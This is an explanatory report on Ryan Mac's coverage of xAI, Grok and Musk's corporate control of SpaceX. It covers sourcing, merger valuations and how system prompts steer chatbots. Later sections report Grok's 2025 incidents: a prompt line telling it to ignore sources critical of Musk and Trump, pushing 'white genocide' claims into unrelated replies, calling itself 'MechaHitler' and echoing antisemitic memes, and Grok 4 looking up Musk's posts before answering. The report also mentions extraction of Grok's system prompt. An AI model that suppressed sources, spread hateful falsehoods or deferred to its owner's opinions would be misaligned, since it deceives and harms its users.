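# Ryan Mac's reporting on xAI, Grok and Elon Musk's AI ambitions

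## Ryan Mac, xAI and how the reporting was done

Ryan Mac is a technology reporter at The New York Times who has covered Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, since at least 2018. He and his colleagues have also reported on xAI, the artificial intelligence company Musk launched in 2023, and its chatbot, Grok. Nolan (2026) noted in *Half of xAI's founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* that xAI merged with X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025. SpaceX bought the merged company in February 2026. Musk therefore runs both the chatbot and the social network where many people encounter it, and xAI publishes little about how he runs them. When Beltran (2025) compiled *The top power players at Elon Musk's OpenAI competitor, xAI*, a list of the company's executives for Fortune, xAI did not answer her questions, and the magazine drew on news reports, government filings and social media posts.

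### Mac's career and his history with Musk

Mac began at Forbes, where he broke the news that the investor Peter Thiel was secretly paying for the wrestler Hulk Hogan's lawsuits against the gossip site Gawker. In 2017 he moved to BuzzFeed News. His reporting there on Facebook won a Mirror Award and a George Polk Award, according to *Ryan Mac*, a page by his publisher, Penguin Random House. The Times hired him in June 2021 to cover "tech accountability". *NY Times hires BuzzFeed's Mac to cover tech accountability* (Roush, 2021) reprints the editors' announcement. In an anecdote there from his student newspaper days at Stanford, a former colleague asked Mac how he got such good details, and he said he went to retirement and goodbye parties to meet new sources. People leaving an organisation also appear often in the xAI reporting.

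Mac's history with Musk began in the summer of 2018, when floodwater trapped a youth football team in a cave in Thailand. Musk had engineers build a small submarine, which the rescuers never used. Vernon Unsworth, a British caver who had mapped part of the system, called the submarine a publicity stunt, and Musk called him "a pedo guy" on Twitter. Musk apologised, then returned to the accusation in late August. Mac emailed Musk to ask about a legal threat from Unsworth's lawyer.

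Musk sent two replies on 30 August. He headed the first "Off the record", told Mac to "stop defending child rapists", swore at him, and alleged that Unsworth had moved to Thailand for a bride who was about 12. BuzzFeed News printed both emails in full, explaining that a conversation is off the record only if both sides agree, and its reporter had not agreed. Musk's motion to dismiss Unsworth's defamation suit relied on the claim that the email was off the record, KQED reported. In a message in the court papers, he wrote that he "didn't expect Buzzfeed to publish" it, according to Fortune (2019).

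For that story, two sources confirmed that the email address was Musk's, and three specialists from the rescue contradicted his claim that organisers had barred Unsworth from the site. Musk wrote that no one had sent him a legal threat before he raised the subject, but Unsworth's lawyer produced confirmation that the letter had gone to Musk's office on 6 August. BuzzFeed News reported that it had found no evidence for the child-bride allegation. In December 2019 a jury decided that Musk had not defamed Unsworth, but the verdict did not address whether the emails were authentic, which Musk took for granted in his own explanation.

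The second clash came on 15 December 2022, seven weeks after Musk bought Twitter, when he suspended about ten journalists, including Mac. He had already banned an account that tracked his private jet, saying it posted "assassination coordinates". Twitter had written its rule against sharing live locations only the day before the suspensions. Musk defended them on safety grounds, saying that a stalker had followed a car carrying one of his children and that journalists had to obey the same rule as everyone else. Several of the journalists replied that they had not broken it. Mac got his account back two days later. In a 2024 radio interview, Fresh Air's *What Musk's Twitter takeover could tell us about a possible government appointment*, he called the suspensions "policymaking on the fly".

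That phrase comes close to the main finding of *Character Limit: How Elon Musk Destroyed Twitter*, Mac's September 2024 book with Kate Conger, a fellow Times reporter. Conger and Mac found that Musk ran Twitter largely on impulse and demanded loyalty from the people who might have restrained him. He cut about 75% of the staff. In one round he emailed employees a form and gave them less than 48 hours to opt in to a "hardcore" Twitter or lose their jobs. Some were on holiday, and for others the email went to spam. The form had no option for leaving, so the personnel department struggled to work out who still worked there.

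The launch of paid verification badges went much the same way. Musk wanted it within two weeks of taking over, just before the 2022 midterm elections, and employees warned that people would buy badges to impersonate others. He delayed the launch until the day after the vote. A fake Eli Lilly account then announced that insulin was free, advertisers complained, and Musk paused the scheme. When he relaunched it, he told worried employees they would "shoot from the hip in real time", Mac said in an interview with Darcy (2024), *'Character Limit' authors get candid about Elon Musk*.

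Conger and Mac both concede points to Musk. Conger told Semafor (2024) that Twitter's previous managers had also thought the company overstaffed and had planned mass layoffs. Mac has praised Community Notes, the feature that lets users attach corrections to posts. He also told Fresh Air that the takeover loans cost more than $1 billion a year in interest, which left Musk little choice but to cut severely. The size of the cuts is therefore weak evidence that Musk acted on a whim. The 48-hour form, the two-week launch and the rule written a day before the suspensions are stronger evidence. Showing that Musk carried those habits over to an AI company would require separate evidence.

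### xAI and Grok

Musk co-founded OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in 2015, but he later came to see it as "effectively controlled" by Microsoft, its biggest investor (Mollman, 2023). He publicly disowned OpenAI in February 2023, after another multibillion-dollar Microsoft investment. The next month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. By July he had launched xAI, a competitor whose staff included engineers from Microsoft and Google. The dispute with OpenAI later went to court, and in 2026 a jury took only a couple of hours to reject Musk's suit, according to Amanpour and Company's *What did we learn from the Elon Musk-Sam Altman trial?*.

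Musk said he was starting a rival to OpenAI to pursue truth. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that ChatGPT's makers were training it "to be politically correct", and that he would build "a maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe", as quoted by Wikipedia. He also tied truth to safety. At a staff meeting in September 2025 he called xAI "the only company where the mission is truth" and warned that forcing an AI to lie or to believe falsehoods risked a dystopian future. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Is Becoming a Leaky Ship* reproduced the remarks from the Times. By Musk's standard, an owner who made a chatbot give false answers would be creating a danger.

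xAI unveiled Grok in November 2023 and advertised it as having "a bit of wit and a rebellious streak", as Pringle (2023) reported in *Meet Grok*. The name is a verb that Robert Heinlein coined in a 1961 science fiction novel for a deep kind of understanding. Grok has its own apps, but its peculiarity is its place on X, where a user can tag it under someone else's post and it replies in public. A bad answer from most chatbots reaches one person. A bad answer from Grok can reach anyone who reads the thread. As a business it was small: *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026), an article from the news outlet Puck, cited a survey of 260,000 Americans in which 0.174% paid for Grok and 6% paid for ChatGPT.

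### The system prompt

Much of the later argument about Grok depends on how a company can change what a chatbot says. A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. The weights don't change when the model answers the public. The company also places a block of ordinary text, called the system prompt, before every user's question. The model processes both texts together, and both shape the answer.

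Suppose a town library runs a chatbot with the system prompt "Recommend books from our catalogue. Keep answers short." A reader asks about volcanoes and gets two titles. The library's manager then adds "Mention the summer reading club whenever you can." The next person who asks about volcanoes gets two titles and a plug for the club, and someone who asks when the library closes might get the plug too. The model's weights haven't changed, and the plugs stop if the manager deletes the line. To retrain the model instead, the library would have to collect many sample conversations, pay for computing time to adjust the weights, and test the result for side effects. Deleting a sentence wouldn't undo the retraining, though the library could go back to a saved copy of the old model.

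One person with access can therefore change a chatbot's answers for everybody in a few minutes. Fortune's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025) covers such a case. In February 2025 Grok was blocking results that named Musk and Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation, and xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee's change to the chatbot's instructions. After Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, according to New England Public Media (2025). That speed fits an edited prompt better than a long retraining run, but an outsider cannot be sure from the answers alone which it was.

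### What the reporters had to work with

To get past the answers, a reporter needs people or documents from inside. Conger and Mac had no access to Musk for *Character Limit*, so they relied on people around him. They treated Walter Isaacson's biography, written with authorised access, as "the voice of Elon", and compared private text messages with public tweets from the same hours. Conger defended this approach by saying that people are unreliable narrators of their own stories. She is right, but that applies to former employees as much as to Musk.

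The xAI coverage relies on recordings more than the book did. For "Since Leaving Washington, Elon Musk Has Been All In on His A.I. Company" (the September 2025 report), the Times listened to a 90-minute presentation Musk gave to his staff. A recording establishes what a speaker said and in what tone, but it is much weaker evidence that the speaker was right. Musk told a staff meeting in February 2026 that a run of departures were layoffs, and attributed them to a "changing organizational structure". The recording proves that he gave this explanation, but not that the people who left would accept it. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reported that he also told the staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", but only other evidence can show whether anyone skipped a safety test as a result.

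Unnamed employees can describe what wasn't recorded, such as who gave an order, who carried it out and what happened that night. The September 2025 report cites "three people familiar" with a message that Musk sent to a group chat of more than 100 employees. Three sources are better than one, and the company could easily refute an invented message with so many witnesses. But readers can't tell from "familiar with" whether the three were in the chat or heard about the message afterwards, possibly all from the same colleague. Unnamed employees are even less reliable when they describe motives, especially Musk's.

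Company documents are most reliable on money and legal rights. A company can be held liable if its S-1, the document it files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, misleads investors, so the figures and voting terms in it deserve more trust than a remark to a journalist. The Times has also reviewed SpaceX financial documents showing that Starlink, the company's satellite internet business, had revenue of roughly $8 billion in 2024, according to TechSpot. But lawyers write filings to protect the company, and a filing is unlikely to explain why an engineer changed a prompt.

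Shared bylines are a smaller difficulty because readers cannot tell which reporter obtained which fact, although having several reporters work on an article helps its accuracy.

### Is the reporting biased?

A defender of Musk could object that Mac and his sources are biased. Musk has sworn at Mac in writing and thrown him off Twitter. Mac is an author of a book with "Destroyed" in the subtitle, and he told Semafor it was "pretty undeniable" that Musk had made Twitter a worse experience. The unnamed sources may hold grudges, particularly those who lost their jobs or left in anger. Gizmodo, itself critical of Musk, described xAI's leakers as current or former staff unhappy with the direction of the business. When The Wall Street Journal published a story from similar sources that same week, Musk's lawyer Alex Spiro disputed much of it.

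Mac told Darcy in an interview that reporters need a thick skin, that he does not take the attacks personally, and that he lets the reporting speak for itself. Any reporter, biased or not, would say the same. A better reply is that outsiders can check much of the material. Filings are public, and Musk's posts are dated and carry his name. After the Times reported on the February 2026 staff meeting, xAI posted the full 45-minute recording on X the same day, according to TechBriefly's *xAI details product roadmap for Grok and Macrohard in public video* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Unveils xAI Overhaul, Lunar AI Ambitions* called the release unusual. The recording let anyone compare the newspaper's account with Musk's words.

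A hostile reporter could quote accurately and still choose the worst quotations. Accounts of private decisions inside xAI also rest mostly on sources whom readers cannot identify. Those accounts are more credible the better they fit public evidence, such as a post by Musk, a changed answer from Grok or a company apology.

### The Times reports and their authors

The main Times reports at issue are these:

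- the September 2025 report, on how Musk ran xAI after leaving Washington;
- a 2025 study of thousands of Grok's answers, which Conger explained on public radio;
- coverage in February 2026 of SpaceX's purchase of xAI and of that month's staff meeting;
- an April 2026 report that Musk was requiring banks working on SpaceX's share sale to buy Grok subscriptions, which Reuters relayed in *Musk asks SpaceX IPO banks to buy Grok AI subscriptions, NYT reports* (2026) and which rested on four unnamed sources, according to MediaPost's *Musk Said To Demand SpaceX IPO Investors Buy Grok Subs*.

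These outside accounts do not establish Mac's byline on any of the four Times stories. Gizmodo named no reporter when it summarised the first. Mac discussed the SpaceX purchase as a guest on KQED's *It's Elon Musk's World. We're Just Living In It* on 13 February 2026, but that does not show that he wrote the newspaper's stories about it. Credit for each of the four belongs to the Times unless a byline or Mac's own words indicate that he worked on it.

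## Mergers, money and voting control

Outside investors set xAI's early valuations. The company announced in May 2024 that it had raised $6 billion at a valuation of $24 billion. It raised another $6 billion that December, at a reported valuation of between $40 billion and $50 billion. In July 2025 it raised $10 billion, half of it borrowed, and The Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX supplied $2 billion of the rest. A round that closed in January 2026 raised $20 billion at a reported valuation of $230 billion. Most of these investors had no duty to back Musk, so the prices they paid are fair evidence of what people thought xAI was worth, and are easier to trust than the prices in his two mergers.

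### The X merger

When xAI bought X in March 2025, Musk announced in a post that the deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion less $12 billion of debt). X's owners received shares in the merged company instead of cash, so the valuations mattered mainly because they determined each side's share. X's owners got 29% of the company and xAI's owners got 71%.

If X was worth less than $33 billion, xAI's owners gave up too much of the merged company. In *Elon Musk is steamrolling Wall Street to become a trillionaire*, a June 2026 interview on The Verge's Decoder podcast, Mac said that the investment firm Fidelity had marked X down to $10 billion before the merger (Patel, 2026). If Fidelity was right, and the $10 billion is taken as the value of X's shares, then X's owners contributed $10 billion to a merged company worth $90 billion and received 29% of it, or about $26 billion.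 The extra $16 billion would have come from xAI's owners.

Normally the buyer's and seller's directors would negotiate over that $16 billion, and the price they agreed on would be some evidence of X's value. Here Musk controlled both companies. Someone who owned half of each would lose about $8 billion as an owner of xAI and gain it back as an owner of X, so they would have little reason to care about the price. An investor who owned only xAI would care a great deal. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) later described both of Musk's mergers as "between entities under common control", an accounting category that let SpaceX combine the past results of all three businesses as if they had always been one company. Common control makes the $33 billion figure poor evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid, though it does not prove the figure was wrong.

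When one person is on both sides of a deal, companies typically form a special committee of directors who are supposed to judge it independently of that person. SpaceX and Tesla each formed one in October 2026, after Musk called a merger of the two companies a "good idea", according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Tesla has thousands of outside shareholders who could sue over a bad price.

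### SpaceX buys xAI

The second merger, in February 2026, valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's owners received a fifth of the combined company. The $250 billion is easier to defend than X's $33 billion because investors had bought xAI shares at nearly that valuation a month earlier. The merger also raised X's value on paper, perhaps to double what it had been ten months before. The 29% that X's former owners held would now be worth $73 billion before dilution from the shares xAI had sold between the mergers.

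X's own business cannot account for that. Patel pointed out to Mac that the S-1 showed X's revenue had fallen by $100 million in a year, with growth only in data sales to AI companies. Mac replied that the buyers included Musk's own AI company. He said X had been "buried twice", first in xAI and then in SpaceX, and had become a commercial afterthought, though it was arguably still Musk's favourite possession. In his view, the valuations "seemingly have no basis in business fundamentals".

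Mac called X a failure as a business but thought Musk was "winning" once xAI and SpaceX were counted. He also warned against believing that Musk had planned it all from the start, since Mac had found no proof in his reporting for the Times or for *Character Limit* that Musk bought Twitter to elect Trump.

### Musk's case for a single company

SpaceX set out the commercial argument in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). X gives Grok a live stream of what people are saying and puts Grok in front of X's users. SpaceX owns the computers that train the model, so it does not have to wait for an outside provider or pay that provider's margin. The company counted 117 million monthly users of Grok's features in March 2026, up from 89 million in December. Patel, who was sceptical of the whole enterprise, agreed that many AI companies would love that kind of distribution.

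SpaceX warns in the same filing that its user totals may include fake and automated accounts. People who tap a Grok button on X are also much less committed customers than the tiny fraction of Americans who pay for Grok.

Rockets are part of the argument because AI needs electricity, and data centres on Earth are running short of it. A satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit, which passes over a given place at the same solar time each day, can collect sunlight almost continuously. SpaceX proposes to launch AI computers on such satellites, potentially millions of them, and connect them to the ground through Starlink. It expects to start as early as 2028. The plan depends on Starship, a giant rocket that had not yet delivered a payload to orbit when SpaceX filed the document.

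At the February 2026 staff meeting, Musk told xAI's employees that the company would need a factory on the moon to build AI satellites and a giant catapult to launch them into space, the Times reported. Launching from the moon would be easier because it has a sixth of Earth's gravity and no air to slow the satellites, but nobody has built a factory of any kind there. On Decoder, Mac put the factory on Mars, apparently by mistake. He saw the space plans as a new story for investors. In his view, rockets and Starlink made "a solid business", but not one worth $1.25 trillion or more, and the promise of data centres in orbit let Musk raise more money.

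A defender could answer that investors have heard such criticism before. SpaceX landed a booster in 2015, and since 2023 it has launched more than 80% of all mass sent to orbit. People who trusted Musk over the sceptics did very well. He was also open about the terms. Investors bought shares even though the front page of the prospectus says that he will control the outcome of shareholder votes.

SpaceX confirmed in *Investor Updates* (2026) that it sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, raising about $75 billion. Asianet Newsable reported that the price valued the company at $1.77 trillion. From then on the market set the price of Musk's AI business, so Mac's phrase fits the mergers better than it fits the public company. Fortune (2026) reported that by early August the shares had lost about half of their $211 peak, which put them well below the $135 sale price. In October Musk promised one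 share to every child in America. Fortune estimated that this would cost $10.5 billion for 72 million children, which implies a price of about $146 a share.

### How half the shares carry 85% of the votes

SpaceX has two main classes of stock. Class A shares, the kind it sold to the public, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. The 20 May filing showed that Musk held 12.3% of Class A shares, 93.6% of Class B shares and 85.1% of all votes, according to investingLive (2026).

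Those three percentages imply that there were about 86 Class B shares for every 100 Class A shares. Of these, Musk held about 80 Class B shares and 12 Class A shares, or about half of the total. Each Class B share carried ten votes and each Class A share carried one, so he had about 812 of the 960 votes, or about 85%.

Mac's figure of "about 85 percent" matches that filing. In the amended version of 3 June, a day before The Verge published the interview, Musk's share of the votes after the sale was 82.4%. The difference has no practical effect, since he needs only a majority. For comparison, Mac put Mark Zuckerberg's share of Meta's votes at about 60%.

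Another clause lets Class B holders elect a majority of the board by themselves, so Musk can sell a lot of stock and still control the board as long as he keeps most of Class B. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called that provision "not common", because boards usually keep the power to fire a chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Public fund overseers complained in a letter to the company that Musk could lose his job only by voting against himself, Fortune (2026) reported.

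Mac reported that SpaceX awarded Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares, which he earns only by meeting targets such as a Mars colony of a million people. Mac said that Musk can already vote those shares, according to a footnote in the S-1, and called this "unheard of". He said Musk can also borrow against them if the board agrees. Patel suggested that the targets exist so that Musk can tell the public he gets nothing until people live on Mars.

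Meta and Alphabet also have super-voting shares, and companies defend them as a way for founders to pursue long-term plans without pressure from investors who want quick returns, as Fortune (2026) explained in February. That defence is stronger for a company that wants to reach Mars than for most. But the shares also leave nobody able to overrule the founder when he is wrong, and the defence does not explain why he should vote shares he has not earned.

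### Is Musk beyond accountability?

Shortly before the share sale, Musk publicly disputed how SpaceX's filing described a contract with Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Companies are supposed to limit their public statements during this "quiet period". Mac told Patel that Musk had broken the rule and would get away with it: "He's just higher than any form of accountability right now."

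Mac is mostly right about shareholders. They cannot outvote Musk, and the Council of Institutional Investors told the company in a letter on 9 June that buyers of Class A shares would have "little or no voice" (CII, 2026). Mac said that Musk fills the board with friends and advisers. IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO* lists directors including SpaceX's finance chief, a Google executive and several venture capitalists, one of whom also sits on Tesla's board.

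It is also difficult for shareholders to sue, because SpaceX's bylaws send most of their disputes to a new Texas business court or to private arbitration. In TechCrunch's *Forget ‘TechnoKing’* (2026), the law professor Ann Lipton said that in most cases "there isn't going to be a lawsuit." She added that Delaware's courts, which Musk left when he moved his companies to Texas, used to watch controlled companies more closely. Her prediction may prove too confident, because no court has yet tested SpaceX's rules, which also ban class actions. Lawyers told Law360 for *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* that somebody will certainly challenge the rules, and that the company could end up with an impractical number of separate arbitrations.

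Shareholders can still sell, but Mac objects that many people will own SpaceX without choosing to, because index funds must buy whatever their index contains. Nasdaq agreed to admit SpaceX to the Nasdaq-100 after 15 days instead of the usual 90 or so. His objection is reasonable, but the S&P 500's managers refused to offer a similar fast track, according to The Information's *SpaceX Forecasted to Burn $350B by 2030* (2026).

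Share sales matter more at SpaceX than they would at a company that funded itself from profits. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX spent $19.6 billion on equipment and construction in the third quarter of 2026, against net income of $4.4 billion, and that analysts expect its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. Musk will have to keep raising outside money, and his voting control does not stop lenders from refusing or demanding conditions, or a low share price from making new stock an expensive way to pay.

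Regulators have so far been weak. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to delay SpaceX's IPO because of "troubling gaps" in the company's books, according to Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks*, but trading began on schedule on 12 June. In 2018 the commission sued Musk over a tweet about taking Tesla private, and he paid a $20 million fine, which was small relative to his wealth. Still, an arbitration clause that binds shareholders does not bind the government. SpaceX also needs government permission for ordinary business, such as the Federal Communications Commission's approval to buy radio frequencies for Starlink's phone service, a purchase The Wall Street Journal put at $8 billion.

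Courts can also still rule against Musk in cases outside shareholder law. He lost to OpenAI before a jury, and people have sued over images that Grok made. Customers have the most power when they have alternatives. Governments that need rockets or Starlink often have none, Mac observed, while a Grok subscriber can switch to ChatGPT in a minute.

Mac's phrase "any form of accountability" is therefore too strong. His claim holds inside the company, where no director or shareholder can remove Musk or force him to change how he runs Grok. The remaining pressure comes mostly from people who can cost Musk money, and they may not care what a chatbot says as long as revenue comes in.

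### xAI's business in late 2026

SpaceX's AI segment took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, $2.56 billion in the second and $7.56 billion in the third, when its revenue overtook Starlink's. In 2025 the AI segment had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion. SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion in the third quarter, including $2.37 billion from Starlink, Gerut reported. That leaves about $0.4 billion for rockets and AI together. If the rocket business lost money again, as it had in both earlier quarters, the AI segment made an operating profit.

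Mac told Decoder in June that SpaceX's investors were buying promises and that "there are no fundamentals here". The October figures have made that remark outdated, but they support another of his points, because much of the new revenue comes from renting computers to Grok's competitors.

In the interview, Mac gave two figures for the Anthropic deal, first $1.25 billion a year and later, twice, $1.25 billion a month. The monthly figure is correct. According to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, 19.5% of SpaceX's second-quarter revenue came from one customer, listed in SpaceX's accounts as "Customer B", which appears to be Anthropic. Total revenue was $7.8 billion, so that customer supplied about $1.5 billion in three months, more than the yearly figure would allow for a full year. At the full monthly rate, Anthropic would pay $3.75 billion a quarter,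 half of the AI segment's third-quarter revenue. Google also rents capacity, for $920 million a month, according to Audible's podcast summary *SpaceX IPO*.

Mac called renting out the computers a good business, but "not what that thing was built for in the first place". He argued that xAI would need the computers itself if Grok were thriving. Musk answered that SpaceX could take some of the capacity back, which would make sense if Grok's models improved. Renting out spare machines is also a sensible way to pay for them, and SpaceX was still adding more. Its computing capacity reached 1.4 gigawatts by the summer, up from 0.4 a year before, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

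The purchases point to the same weakness in xAI's own products. In the second quarter, SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. That was nearly 19 times the AI segment's 2025 revenue. Mac read the deal as an attempt "to get back in the game", after Musk had admitted that xAI was not built right the first time. Mac ranked Grok fourth, fifth or sixth among AI models, at least in popularity. The Information reported in June that some xAI staff had been using personal accounts to access Anthropic's models.

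xAI did not stop building. It released Grok 4.5, its largest model, in July and an agent called Grok Bot, which carries out tasks on a computer of its own, in August. But on 7 October Musk announced that Grok Bot would also run on outside models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and would use "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*. He did not say which tasks would go to which model. That same week he said that SpaceXAI, as the business was by then called, would become SpaceXSI. A customer who gives Grok Bot a job may now get work done by Claude, a model that Musk's engineers did not train, although SpaceX can still write the instructions that go with the request.

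## Why Grok echoed Musk and praised Hitler

Grok's answers embarrassed xAI four times between February and July 2025. The company blamed each episode on a mistake and changed the software within days. In September the Times traced two of them to Musk.

### February: sources to ignore

The February instruction that blocked results about Musk and Trump read "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". X users found it in Grok's system prompt, and xAI removed it after they complained. Igor Babuschkin, the chief engineer, blamed a former OpenAI employee. Fortune reported that he said the employee had made the change without asking anyone and that Musk "was not involved at any point". Babuschkin also said the episode showed that "the system is working as it should", because xAI let users read its prompts.

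His denial is plausible. The week before, Babuschkin had stepped in after Grok told users that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, so an employee could easily have decided to protect Musk without being told to. Open prompts helped outsiders catch the change, but only after it went live, and by Babuschkin's own account one employee had been able to make it alone.

### May: "white genocide"

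When a user asked Grok on 14 May to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, Grok replied with a discussion of "white genocide" in South Africa, Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported. Grok brought the false claim into other unrelated conversations for several hours, and someone then deleted many of the replies. xAI ignored reporters for more than a day before announcing that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change had bypassed the company's code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

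xAI promised extra checks, constant monitoring and publication of its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It blamed the same change for an answer in which Grok doubted that the Nazis killed six million Jews. But it disclosed neither the employee's name nor the wording, according to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*. Grok told users that the prompt required it to accept the claim and to raise it even in unrelated conversations, though chatbots often make up such details.

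According to the September 2025 report, Musk complained in the staff group chat that Grok was too woke, and an engineer responded by altering the chatbot that same night. The Times had three sources for the message, but the passage Gizmodo reproduced gives no separate source for what the engineer did or why. xAI's timestamp of 3:15 a.m. slightly supports the account, since it is consistent with someone working late after a complaint from Musk.

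Both accounts can be true, because an engineer who skips the review process to please the owner has still made an unauthorized change. In that case, xAI's statement was accurate but left out the reason for the change. Neither account suggests that Musk asked for South Africa to come up in answers about baseball.

### July: "MechaHitler"

In June, the month before the July episode, Grok said that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. That is correct, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". He also asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in rewriting the chatbot, and some suggested Holocaust denial, Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* reported.

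On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over that weekend the company added two instructions to Grok's system prompt, to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims it could substantiate. Fortune (2025) described an apparent tilt to the right, including an answer that mentioned "needed reforms like Project 2025", a conservative plan for the federal government.

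On 8 July Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. It wrongly linked a woman in a screenshot to an X account under the surname Steinberg and added "Every damn time", an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with "this problem", Grok named Hitler. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line and stopped Grok's text replies that day.

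Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". xAI apologised later that week and gave a fuller account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduced. xAI said an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had brought back abandoned instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Engineers removed lines in turn to find the cause, and blamed three. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging".

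Grok reads the thread before it replies, so following an instruction to match the tone of a thread full of hate speech meant producing more hate speech. Neo-Nazi accounts took advantage of this. But Musk's explanation is much weaker given that xAI's own instructions had told Grok to go along with users. In some cases, Grok also produced Nazi references without any prompting.

The company's account has other gaps. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps running notes on xAI, pointed out that the line about offending people did not appear in the prompts xAI had published. So when outsiders most needed xAI to keep the promise it made in May, it didn't. The 16-hour window also leaves out 5 July, before the update, when Grok wrote that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios. Another developer, Ian Bicking, objected that a small prompt change does not turn other companies' models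 into Nazis. If he is right, the prompt set off the behaviour, but something in the model or its safeguards allowed it.

According to the Times, Musk had taken control of the chatbot from several researchers before the episode and given it to two other employees, who tried to make Grok "edgier" so it would go viral on X. Gizmodo's summary attributes the Times account to anonymous sources without saying how many supported this part, so it is harder to assess than the group chat. The lines xAI blamed read like the work of people who wanted attention, but xAI called them deprecated, so they may date from well before the two employees took over.

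### Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. The researcher Jeremy Howard asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. A caption reading "Considering Elon Musk's views" appeared, the model consulted 29 of Musk's posts, and it answered "Israel", according to Gizmodo's *Researchers find Grok 4 checking Elon Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions*.

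In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reported getting the same result on his first attempt. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok wrote a long comparison of the two sides. For another user, Grok looked up its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". Willison then got Grok to print its system prompt, which contained no instruction to consult Musk. His best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it looked for Musk's opinion when asked for its own. He thought there was "a good chance" that nobody had intended this.

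xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later. It added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A note in the prompt said that copying Musk was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised a fix to the model itself, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The company also had to fix a related fault. Users who asked Grok 4 for its surname sent it searching the web, where it found jokes about MechaHitler and adopted the name.

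eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reported that xAI had told Grok to give extra weight to Musk's posts. The prompt lines that Willison published contain nothing of the kind, and eWeek also wrongly reported that xAI blamed a rogue employee for MechaHitler. Grok 4 displayed its searches to anyone who opened its reasoning, which would be a strange way to carry out a secret order.

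### The Times test of Grok's politics

On 2 September 2025, The Times published a more systematic study, "How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image". In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) credits it to Stuart A. Thompson, Teresa Mondría Terol, Kate Conger and Dylan Freedman, and does not list Mac.

The reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and sent them to Grok through its API, which lets software query the model directly. Each time, they put a different historical system prompt before the questions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes this as a way of recreating Grok's older behaviour. If only the prompt changes, the prompt explains any difference beyond the ordinary variation between answers. The Times analysed thousands of answers, which makes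 chance a less likely explanation.

By 11 July more than half the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy, and about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). That is at least 21 questions to the right and about 14 to the left. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reported that the first update after MechaHitler pushed answers well to the left and that xAI reversed this within days.

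One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok replied that it could not answer without "neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, it replied that the data pointed to more violent incidents on the left. That is false according to NPR's account of the evidence, so in this case the new prompt made Grok less accurate as well as more conservative.

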